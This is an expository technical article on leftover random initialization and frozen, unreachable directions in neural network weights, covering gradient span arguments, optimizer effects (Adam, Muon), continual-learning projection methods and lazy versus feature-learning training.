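# Leftover random initialization and unreachable activation directions in neural network weights

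## What a trained weight matrix is made of

Initialization residue is the part of a trained neural network's weights that remains from the random draw at the start of training, possibly shrunk. It sits in the same matrices as whatever the network learned, and nothing in a saved model distinguishes the two. A related problem concerns weights of any origin that act only on internal signals that no input produces. Both matter most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes by examining its parts. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compared this work to reverse engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions. Unlike a compiler, which starts from an empty file, training starts from a file full of random instructions and overwrites only some of them.

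### Layers, updates and singular values

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, the activation vector $x$, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly input $j$ affects output $i$. Many layers then apply a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the layers share a vector at each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has no preferred axes, so rotating it together with every matrix that acts on it would not change the model's behavior. The useful pieces of a matrix are therefore often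 directions, meaning combinations of coordinates, rather than single entries.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into such pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each piece measures how much of the activation vector lies along the input direction $v_k$, multiplies that amount by the strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_k$. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, and the spectral norm is the largest strength. A matrix of independent random numbers has full rank, so an activation along any input direction $v_k$ produces a nonzero output.

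Training begins with such a matrix, $W_0$. The training program runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and the optimizer turns the gradient into a small step. After $T$ steps,

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2 + \dots + \Delta W_T .$$

The two parts of this sum look very different. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) writes a plain gradient step on one example as $\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, h^\top$, where $h$ is the activation vector that entered the layer, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. That matrix has rank one, and its input direction is $h$. A step on a batch averages many such matrices, but its strength stays concentrated in a few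 directions. In networks with hidden layers 300 neurons wide, trained on small photographs, Yang and colleagues found that the stable rank of an update (roughly, the number of directions that carry its strength) stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches. For purely linear layers, *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) writes the whole trained matrix as the random start plus one outer product for each training step.

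The update differs from the initialization in the size of its entries as well as in rank. If an $n \times n$ initial matrix $W_0$ and its update both have spectral norm around 1, then according to Yang and colleagues the typical entry is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $W_0$ and about $1/n$ in the update. For $n = 4{,}096$, the update's entries are about 64 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. Training can therefore change the layer's response to the inputs that matter by as much as $W_0$ contributes, while changing a typical weight by only a percent or two.

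The sum also hides a complication, because some of the updates go into erasing $W_0$. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) gives an exact solution for a model that consists of a single matrix:

$$W(\tau) = W_0\, e^{-(K+\kappa I)\tau} + \text{a term fitted to the data}.$$

Here $K$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\tau$ is training time, and $\kappa$ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Along an input direction with variance $\lambda$, training multiplies the starting values by $e^{-(\lambda+\kappa)\tau}$. Without weight decay, a direction with variance 1 keeps less than 1% of its starting values at $\tau = 5$, a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 95%, and a direction with no variance keeps all of them however long training runs. $W - W_0$ is therefore not a clean record of learning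 either, because it contains a negative copy of whatever part of $W_0$ training erased.

### One matrix, three conditions

Training may leave a weight unchanged or change it only a little, and a weight may act on activations that never occur. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a layer with three inputs and two ReLU outputs is enough to distinguish them. Suppose there is no weight decay and the preceding layer also ends in a ReLU, so $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are never negative.

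$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.30 & 0.40 \\ -0.60 & -0.20 & -0.10 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.70 & -0.31 & -0.90 \\ -0.60 & -0.20 & -0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row holds only negative weights. Because the inputs are never negative, the second neuron's weighted sum never rises above zero, so its ReLU outputs zero and the row receives no gradient. The row keeps its initial random values, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ are often positive. In the top row, the weight on $x_2$ received updates throughout training but ended almost where it started. The weight on $x_3$ moved from 0.40 to −0.90 early in training, when $x_3$ was often positive. Then the preceding layer changed, and $x_3$ has been zero on every training input since.

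| Weight | Start | End | Never changed | Changed only a little | Its input no longer occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{11}$ | 0.50 | 1.70 | no | no | no |
| $W_{12}$ | −0.30 | −0.31 | no | yes | no |
| $W_{13}$ | 0.40 | −0.90 | no | no | yes |
| $W_{21}$ | −0.60 | −0.60 | yes | no | no |
| $W_{23}$ | −0.10 | −0.10 | yes | no | yes |

Of the three weights in $W$ with the largest magnitude, only 1.70 affects the outputs on the training inputs. Setting the other two, −0.90 and −0.60, to zero leaves those outputs unchanged. Subtracting $W_0$ does not identify which weights matter, because the largest change from initialization, −1.30, is in the weight on the dead input.

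Residue is vestigial if removing it or redrawing it at random does not change the network's outputs on the inputs considered. The weight −0.31 is residue but not vestigial, because the output depends on it. The weight −0.90 is idle but not residue. Deleting the bottom row, which is also residue, is safe, but redrawing it might not be, because a new draw with positive entries would activate the neuron.

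In a large layer, the same distinctions apply to directions. The input span is the set of all linear combinations of the activation vectors that the layer receives on a given set of inputs. A component of $W$ that acts only on directions orthogonal to this span adds nothing to the layer's output on those inputs, whether its values are random or were once learned.

### Unused on which inputs?

On any single input, most of a network is idle. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits 24 weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which mattered on at least some text. It estimates that the model needs 205 of these, on average, at any one token position. A piece can be idle at a position because it reads a direction orthogonal to the current activation vector, or because it feeds a ReLU neuron that is off. The estimate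 is rough. Scaling down the supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and searching for the most damaging combination over 160 optimization steps moved the output far from the original model's. Still, even if the true number were several times 205, most pieces would be idle at most positions and used at others.

Being idle on the whole training distribution is a much stronger condition, and $W_{13}$ meets it. But this only describes the weight's behavior on that data, and if another input makes $x_3$ positive again, the weight of −0.90 acts at full strength.

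The bottom row is idle on every possible input because its weights are negative and the preceding ReLU makes its inputs nonnegative, so their weighted sum cannot be positive. We can show this without any data. If the ReLU were removed, we could only say that the row is idle on the inputs we had tested.

### Degenerate parameters

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) treat idle weights as part of a wider problem called degeneracy, in which many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. They call this an obstacle to reverse engineering, because parameters that take no part in the computation may hide the structure of those that do. Some degeneracy comes from the architecture. In an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, only the product of the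 matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ affects the output, so their separate entries are partly arbitrary.

To say when two settings compute the same function, the paper defines a behavioral loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the original network $\theta^*$ and those of an altered one $\theta$:

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

A change of parameters is free if this stays at zero over the training inputs. The paper then derives three internal sources of freedom.

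A layer's inputs can be linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them is zero on every training example. The weights on that combination can then take any value without changing the layer's outputs on those examples. There is one such weight per output, so one missing input direction frees 3,072 parameters in a layer with 3,072 outputs. The dead input $x_3$ is the simplest case.

The gradients that reach a layer can be linearly dependent too. If the network's final output does not respond to some combination of the layer's outputs, the weights that produce that combination are free, one for each input. The silent neuron in the small matrix is an example. The guarantee is weaker here because a zero derivative covers only small changes, and a large enough change to the bottom row would switch the neuron on.

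Two ReLU neurons can also be synchronized, meaning that they switch on and off on exactly the same training inputs. If you mix their incoming weights with an invertible matrix of positive numbers and apply the inverse to their outgoing weights, the network's outputs on the training inputs stay the same. Both neurons may be essential, but their individual weights are partly arbitrary. Even a single ReLU neuron has some of this freedom, since doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output.

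Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues do not present this as a complete account, and they do not expect to find exactly free directions in real networks. Measured activations always vary a little in every direction, so in practice one counts the directions that are free within some tolerance, and they leave open how to choose it. They also address the objection that a weight which is free on the training data may matter on other data. They argue that weight decay pushes such weights towards zero, so a well-regularized network does not respond to directions absent from its training data. This depends on how much weight decay is used in training. Without any, the weights on an unseen direction keep whatever values they had and act on unfamiliar inputs.

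Free directions can also interfere with one another. With a loss of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ and both weights at zero, moving either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it. So testing components one at a time and finding each of them idle does not show that all of them can be removed together. Conversely, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point to pairs of components that cancel each other, so that one can remove both together but neither alone.

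Degeneracy means that some weights can change without affecting the trained network's behavior, while residue is the part of a weight left over from its random initialization. A free weight may still hold its initial value, a shrunken remnant of it, or a value like the −0.90 above.

### What a reader of weights is up against

Leftover randomness makes trained matrices look as if they contain less learned structure than they do. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) found that the signs of trained weights are almost indistinguishable from coin flips, largely because most weights keep their initial sign. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reported that at small learning rates the singular values of the weights keep their initial distribution through training, so a random-looking spectrum does not prove that a layer is untrained. Learned structure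 can also be hidden for other reasons. Voss and colleagues showed that an image classifier has boundary detectors that earlier neurons excite in some contexts and inhibit in others. Multiplying the intervening weights together cancels the two effects, so the connection seems absent.

The reverse error is to infer from the weights a structure that the network's behavior lacks. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router matrix scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Adding the same vector to every expert's router weights makes those weights more similar, but it shifts every score for a given token by the same amount, so the routing does not change. Real models differ in this way. The average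 similarity between experts' router weights is 0.000 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.505 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but a measure of how evenly the router spreads its probabilities is 94.4% of its maximum in both.

How much the starting values matter depends on how the weights are analyzed. *AI Engram* (2026), which looks for traces of particular memories in weights, treats the whole trained matrix as the learned update, assuming that a random start adds negligible structure. Whatever remains of the starting values is then counted as learned, even though it is random. Huang and colleagues instead subtract an earlier checkpoint, which cancels the starting values common to both. When they injected arithmetic errors into the training of a language model with 8 billion parameters, the spectra of these differences departed from those of a healthy run about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

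This suggests interpreting a weight matrix only after three steps. The first is to predict, from the architecture and training recipe, which components could still hold their starting values or lie outside the input span. The second is to compare the weights with $W_0$ or an early checkpoint, or with the predictions of random-matrix theory if neither was saved. The third is to remove or redraw the suspect components and compare the outputs on a stated set of inputs. In the small matrix above, a reader who skipped all three steps would look for a meaning in −0.90, and one who skipped only the third would have more reason to, because that weight moved farther than any other.

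## Which weight directions training can change

Training can leave part of a weight matrix exactly as it was initialized. In a linear layer, the gradient for each output's weights is a sum of the layer's input activation vectors, each scaled by an error signal. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot change how the layer responds to a direction orthogonal to all of those vectors.

### The gradient lies in the input span

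When the weights of a layer $z = Wx$ change by a small amount $dW$, its output changes by $dW\,x$. The loss then changes by $g^\top dW\,x$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The slope for a single weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, so the whole gradient is the outer product behind the rank-one update of the previous section:

$$\nabla_W L = g\,x^\top .$$

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive the gradient $g x^\top$ for a squared loss, where $g$ is the prediction error $Wx - y$. Nonlinear units and other losses change $g$ but not the factor $x^\top$. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to every patch of an image, the patches take the place of $x$.

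A batch averages one such product per example, so each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of input vectors. Let $S$ be the input span over the whole of training, and let $v$ be any direction orthogonal to $S$. Every input satisfies $x^\top v = 0$, so $\nabla_W L\, v = 0$ for every batch. Multiplying the update $W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\nabla_W L$ by $v$ gives $W_{t+1}v = W_t v$, and applying this at every step gives

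$$W_T\, v = W_0\, v .$$

The frozen component of $W$ is the part that acts only on such directions. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto $S$, the frozen component is $W(I-P)$, and it equals $W_0(I-P)$ however long training runs. This holds for any loss, network depth and choice of other layers, provided every update is a sum of gradients. Weight decay violates that condition and shrinks the frozen component a little at each step.

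The span $S$ includes the activations from every training step, which matters in hidden layers because their inputs change as earlier layers learn. Using only the finished model's activations, we would wrongly conclude that training never changed the weight of −0.90 in the previous section's small matrix. $S$ is also the span of the activation vectors without their mean subtracted. An input that always equals 1 has zero variance, but its weight still trains just as a bias does.

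The same argument applies to the output side. Each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of error signals, so if no error signal has a component along an output direction $u$, $u^\top W$ keeps its starting value. Neurons with zero gradient are a special case.

### A leftover weight of 0.8

Take a layer with three inputs, one output and no bias, where the third input is always 0. The starting row is $(0.5, -0.3, 0.8)$ and the target is $2x_1 - x_2$. On the input $(1, 1, 0)$ the layer outputs 0.2 when the target is 1, so the error is −0.8 and the gradient is $(-0.8, -0.8, 0)$. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves the row to $(0.58, -0.22, 0.8)$. With enough different inputs, training ends at

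$$w = (2, -1, 0.8).$$

The loss is zero, and the third weight still has its random initial value of 0.8. It contributes $0.64/5.64$, or about 11%, of the row's squared norm. On the unseen input $(0, 0, 1)$, the layer outputs this initial value, 0.8. If the third weight had started at −1.3, the training loss would still be zero, but the output on that input would be −1.3.

The leftover is easy to see here because the missing direction lines up with a coordinate. Suppose we rotate the coordinates, replacing $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $(x_2+x_3)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_2-x_3)/\sqrt2$. The trained row becomes $(2, -0.14, -1.27)$, while a row without the leftover would be $(2, -0.71, -0.71)$. Each of the last two trained weights now mixes a learned value with a random one, and they differ in size only because of the leftover. A residual stream has no preferred axes, so we have no reason to expect a missing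 direction to line up with a coordinate.

### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Few large models train with plain gradient descent, so we have to check whether the proof holds for other optimizers. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients. Every term in that sum has its rows in $S$, so the sum does too, and the frozen component doesn't change. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson et al., 2017) shows that, for least-squares problems, any method that combines only gradients and its own earlier weights stays in the span of the data if it starts there. When started from zero, gradient descent, momentum and several related methods all reach the solution with the smallest norm, which would be $(2, -1, 0)$ in the example above.

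Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Suppose a layer has two inputs and every training input is a multiple of $(1, 2)$. The gradient always points along $(1, 2)$ or its opposite, but Adam's division makes both coordinates the same size, so its first step goes along $(1, 1)$. We can split that step into a part inside the span and a part outside it:

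$$(1,1) = 0.6\,(1,2) + 0.2\,(2,-1).$$

The part outside the span accounts for 10% of the step's squared length. The ratio between the two gradients never changes, so every later step lies on the same line and this part does not average out.

In the following table, the starting weights are $(0.5, -0.3)$, and the target on the input $(1, 2)$ is 3. The last column gives the output on $(2, -1)$, the direction absent from the training data. This output was 1.30 before training.

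| Optimizer | Direction of first step | Final weights | Output on $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(1,2)$ | $(1.12, 0.94)$ | 1.30 |
| Momentum | $(1,2)$ | $(1.12, 0.94)$ | 1.30 |
| Adam | $(1,1)$ | $(1.53, 0.73)$ | 2.33 |
| Muon | $(1,2)$ | $(1.12, 0.94)$ | 1.30 |

After training with Adam, the component outside the span is therefore the random initialization plus a by-product of learning something else. An input coordinate that is always exactly zero is an exception, because its weight's gradient is zero at every step and Adam leaves the weight unchanged. The leftover 0.8 would survive Adam, but the component along a missing direction that mixes several coordinates would generally change.

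Wilson and colleagues show that the difference can decide whether a model works. They proved that if a solution proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ exists, Adam started from zero converges to it. They also built a classification task where this solution gives equal weight to one useful feature and two features that are always 1, so it labels every new example positive. Gradient descent made no errors on the same task, as long as positive examples were not too rare. But *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) gives simulated cases in which adaptive methods miss the smallest-norm solution and classify new data better.

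How far Adam can stray has a bound. *Subspace Networks* (2025), which is about training language models over slow connections, considers a vector whose coordinates an optimizer rescales by different factors. If the largest factor is $\Gamma$ times the smallest, the part of the result orthogonal to the original vector is at most $(\Gamma-1)/2$ of the result's length. In the example, $\Gamma = 2$, so the bound is 50% of the length and the actual figure is 32%. The paper goes on to prove that the share of an AdamW step outside the gradients' subspace tends to zero if the gradients' variance does. (AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay term.)

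That theorem only weakly supports expecting a clean frozen component. It relies on the small constant $\epsilon$ that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the denominator becomes the same for every weight only when gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$. With the usual default of $10^{-8}$ and a gradient of $10^{-5}$, the theorem's bound on the share outside the subspace is in the hundreds, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. The training method in the same paper keeps each row in its subspace exactly, without relying on the theorem, by replacing Adam's separate scale factor for each weight with one per row.

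The paper also measured the gradients of an eight-layer language model and found that their stable rank stayed below about 5 throughout training. The input span can still have more than five dimensions, because stable rank gives little weight to weak directions and successive gradients can occupy different directions.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, changes the strengths of whole directions. It takes the momentum matrix, keeps its singular vectors and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) describes. The row space of the step is therefore the row space of the momentum, which lies in $S$. Muon's practical version avoids computing an SVD by repeating a polynomial step,

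$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X .$$

Each term is a matrix times $X$, so every new row stays in the span of the old rows, even when the approximation is poor.

The guarantee depends on a convention. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) notes that when the gradient lacks full rank, the optimization problem behind Muon has more than one solution, and the usual choice is to leave zero singular values at zero. Software that set them to 1 instead would fill the missing directions with arbitrary vectors and overwrite the frozen component.

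Muon leaves a direction with no activation exactly frozen, but it may train one with very little activation far sooner than gradient descent would. With the common coefficients, the slope of the polynomial at zero is $a = 3.4445$, so five repetitions multiply a tiny singular value by about 485. The Muon code in NequIP, a software package for modeling atoms, follows this recipe, with coefficients documented as maximizing the slope at zero. A direction with one ten-thousandth of the momentum's overall size comes out at about 0.05, while the strong directions come out near 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) stresses that sufficiently small singular values never reach 1.

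### The frozen subspace

Whether the frozen component does harm depends on the inputs the model receives later. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated the harm in one case. A "teacher" with random weights $\bar w$ labels $P$ random examples with $N$ inputs each, and noise is added to the labels. A linear "student" starts from its own random weights and trains on those examples by gradient descent.

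They write the student's weights along the eigenvectors of the input correlation matrix $XX^\top$. Call these coordinates $z_i$, the teacher's $\bar z_i$ and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each coordinate then learns independently:

$$\tau \frac{dz_i}{dt} = (\bar z_i - z_i)\,\lambda_i + \tilde\epsilon_i\sqrt{\lambda_i},$$

where $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate and $\tilde\epsilon_i$ comes from the label noise. When $\lambda_i = 0$ the right-hand side is zero, so $z_i$ stays at its starting value. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. With fewer examples than inputs, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all directions belongs to it, where $\alpha = P/N$.

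The frozen directions have no effect on the training error, because each coordinate's mismatch with the teacher enters that error multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. With fewer examples than inputs, the training error goes to zero whatever the starting weights were. New examples, however, come from the full distribution and do have components along the frozen directions, where the student still applies its random weights. After long training these directions add

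$$(1-\alpha)\left(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2\right)$$

to the test error, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the teacher's weights and $\sigma_0^2$ that of the student's starting weights.

With 500 examples, 1,000 inputs and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, half the directions are frozen. They add 0.5 to the error of a student that starts from zero, because it cannot learn the teacher's weights in those directions. Starting weights as large as the teacher's raise this contribution to 1.0, while starting weights with a variance of 0.01 raise it only to 0.505. When there are more examples than inputs, no direction is frozen and the starting weights eventually stop mattering. The same freezing occurs in the deep linear networks that Advani and Saxe analyze, which have one output and small starting weights.

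The penalty exists because the training sample was too small to cover the directions in which inputs vary. If the missing directions are missing from all future inputs too, the frozen component is vestigial and costs nothing. An attacker can still use it, though. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied classifiers whose training data lie in a subspace that lacks $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions. They trained only the first layer, so its weights along the missing directions stayed exactly as initialized. For an input that activates $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons, they proved that the slope of the output along the missing directions is, with high probability, at least

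$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

With half the neurons active and three quarters of the directions missing, that is about 0.43 regardless of the network's size. A typical input has length around $\sqrt d$, so a push off the data subspace that is small relative to the input can change the output a lot. Melamed and colleagues also proved that pushing in one fixed direction can flip the label of any point in the subspace, with only the size of the push varying. That result requires many missing directions, about 65,600 for 100 hidden neurons and 100,000 inputs, which they attribute to their method of proof.

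Their experiments test the cause more directly. They reduced MNIST images of handwritten digits to 32 directions and trained three-layer networks on them, dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. Then they searched for the smallest change to each of 200 points that would flip its label. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to fool with changes outside the data subspace but had almost no effect on how easily changes inside it fooled them. We would expect this if the vulnerability outside the subspace comes from untrained weights.

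### Freezing directions on purpose

The same identity is useful in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. Learning a new task usually worsens performance on old ones because the weight updates change the network's responses to old inputs. If the updates had no component along any old activation vector, those responses could not change.

Saha and colleagues' method, Gradient Projection Memory, enforces this. After each task it collects activation vectors at every layer, computes their SVD and stores the leading directions as the columns of a matrix $M$. While the network learns the next task, the method replaces each gradient $G$ with

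$$G - G\,M M^\top .$$

The resulting step satisfies $\Delta W M = 0$, so the layer's output stays the same for any old input in the stored span. The next layer then receives its old inputs unchanged, and the same holds for each later layer. Training on the new task can't change the weights along the stored directions, just as if the new task's inputs had no component along them.

With Adam, the order of projection and rescaling matters, because rescaling a gradient that has already been projected could push the step back into the protected directions. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called Adam-NSCL. As described in *LibContinual* (2025), a software library that includes it, the method requires the parameter update itself to produce zero when multiplied by the old tasks' features.

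Both methods have to approximate, since measured activations rarely leave any direction completely empty. Gradient Projection Memory stores only enough directions to capture a chosen share of the activations' total squared size. Adam-NSCL treats the directions with the smallest singular values as if they were empty. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), projection methods leave smaller and smaller subspaces for new tasks and work less well when the tasks' inputs overlap heavily.

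*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds its "null space" from the SVD of the weights, assuming that the model stores little in directions with small singular values. The input-span theorem does not support this assumption. A frozen random component can have large singular values and store nothing, and a direction with a small singular value may carry strong activations.

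### When "never" becomes "very slowly"

Since few directions in real networks are completely empty, the useful question is how fast each one trains. The exponential decay of the single-matrix model in the previous section gives the answer. For a squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, the share of the starting value that survives $T$ steps of gradient descent is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T},$$

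where $\lambda$ is the average squared activation along the direction, which equals its variance when the mean is zero. The starting value halves about every $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.1:

| Variance of the direction | Steps to halve the starting value | Share left after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 690 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 69,000 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 million | 99% |
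| 0 | never | 100% |

The threshold is near $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$, which is 0.0001 here. Training leaves directions far below it almost unchanged. Training longer or raising the learning rate lowers the threshold, but gradient descent becomes unstable when $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. A direction with a millionth of the largest variance therefore needs at least about 350,000 steps to lose half its starting value.

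The spectrum of the activations determines whether this line separates two distinct groups. In Advani and Saxe's model with half as many examples as inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues begin at 0.086, while the frozen directions have eigenvalues of exactly zero. By $t = 100\tau$, training has removed more than 99.9% of the initial weight along even the slowest trained direction. With as many examples as inputs, the eigenvalues run continuously down to zero, so at any stopping time some directions are only partly trained.

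Real images look more like the second case. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 of the 784 directions in MNIST hold 95% of the variance, as do 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On average, each remaining direction has about 1/80 of the variance of a leading direction in MNIST and about 1/250 in CIFAR-10. With that much variance, the weights still learn along these directions, but slowly. Some of the directions may have much less variance than average.

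These speeds apply to gradient descent, and Adam changes them considerably. If an input coordinate is 1,000 times smaller than the others, the gradient for its weight is also 1,000 times smaller, but Adam's first step on that weight is as large as on any other. The weight's later progress depends more on how consistent successive gradients are than on their size. *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026) describes Muon's rescaling as amplifying rare directions that the momentum would otherwise suppress, though near a minimum it may mostly amplify noise. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) notes that, without gradient noise, Muon's step stays the same size however small the gradient becomes. The paper models a noisy gradient as a small signal plus an independent random number in each entry. This model doesn't fit a direction with no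 activation, where the sampling noise is also exactly zero, but it suits one with a little activation. There, random movement from the optimizer may replace the random starting value before the layer learns anything useful.

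## How far weights move from their starting values in lazy and feature-learning training

Weights do train along directions that carry strong activations, but they may move far or hardly at all. In lazy training, a network fits its data while staying so close to its starting weights $W_0$ that it behaves like its linear approximation there, and its hidden representations barely change. In feature learning, the hidden representations change substantially. In a wide network, the usual measure of how far the weights moved is small in both regimes, so it is a poor way to tell them apart.

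### Output scale and width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, treat a network as a function $h(w)$ of its weights and compare it with its linearization at the starting weights $w_0$:

$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)\,(w - w_0).$$

Here $Dh(w_0)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The linearized model is linear in the weights, though generally not in the inputs. Every smooth network stays close to its linearization for the first few training steps. Training is lazy if the network stays close to its linearization until training ends.

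For that to happen, the loss has to fall a lot before the derivatives change much. For a squared loss with target $y^*$, Chizat and colleagues show that this holds when

$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0) - y^*\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0)\rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where $D^2h$ measures how fast the derivatives themselves change. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we multiply the network's output by a factor $\alpha$ and keep its initial output near zero, $\kappa$ falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. So does the distance that the weights travel.

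A model with a single weight shows why. Let its output be $\alpha(w^2-1)$, start at $w=1$ and train towards a target of 1.

| | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Final weight | 1.414 | 1.00499 |
| Final weight of the linearized model | 1.5 | 1.005 |
| Change in the derivative | 41% | 0.5% |

Both versions fit the target exactly. With the larger output scale, a tiny change in the weight is enough, so the derivative barely changes.

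Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every starting weight multiplies the output scale by 8. Width can also make training lazy, depending on how the network scales the sum over its neurons. For a two-layer network with $m$ neurons whose summed output is multiplied by $\alpha(m)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the average $\kappa$, up to constants, by

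$$m^{-1/2} + \frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

With $\alpha(m) = 1/\sqrt m$, both terms go to zero as the width $m$ grows, so training becomes lazy. With $\alpha(m) = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1 and the neurons can keep moving.

With 10,000 neurons and a factor of $1/\sqrt m = 0.01$, the neurons' random starting outputs mostly cancel, so their scaled sum is around 1. If each neuron then shifts its output by only 0.01 in the helpful direction, the scaled sum changes by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. With a factor of $1/m$, each neuron would have to shift by about 1 to produce the same change.

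### The tangent kernel and a test for the regime

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe the same regime through a function of two inputs. For a network $f$ with one output and parameters $\theta_p$, the tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

It measures how much a gradient step on input $x'$ changes the output on input $x$. Under a squared loss with $N$ examples and very small steps, the output on any input follows

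$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac1N\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr).$$

Normally the kernel changes as the weights do, which makes this equation hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues studied networks whose layers divide their weighted sums by the square root of the number of inputs. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the initial weights and stays constant during training. The architecture and initialization scale determine this kernel, and the labels don't affect it. Because the kernel is constant, the equation becomes linear, and the error decays exponentially along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions.

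The lower layers still contribute to learning in this limit. As in the example with 10,000 neurons, each hidden activation changes less as width grows, but Jacot and colleagues note that the changes remain significant collectively.

We can test directly whether training was lazy by comparing the kernel on a small set of inputs at the starting and trained weights. In the one-weight model above, the kernel is $4\alpha^2w^2$, so training doubles it when $\alpha = 1$ and raises it by 1% when $\alpha = 100$. This test needs $W_0$, or at least the random seed and code that produced it. Without $W_0$, we can still get a hint from the weight spectrum. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* associates an unchanged spectrum with lazy training and an emerging outlier with possible feature learning.

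For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation, the share of neurons that are active on the same inputs before and after training. A value near 100% strongly suggests that the network has stayed in its linear regime. When they raised the output scale of an image classifier from 1 to $10^7$, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped and then leveled off as training became lazy. They also trained wider versions of two standard architectures, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both normally and at the extreme scale. At the extreme scale, the share was 100%.

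| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

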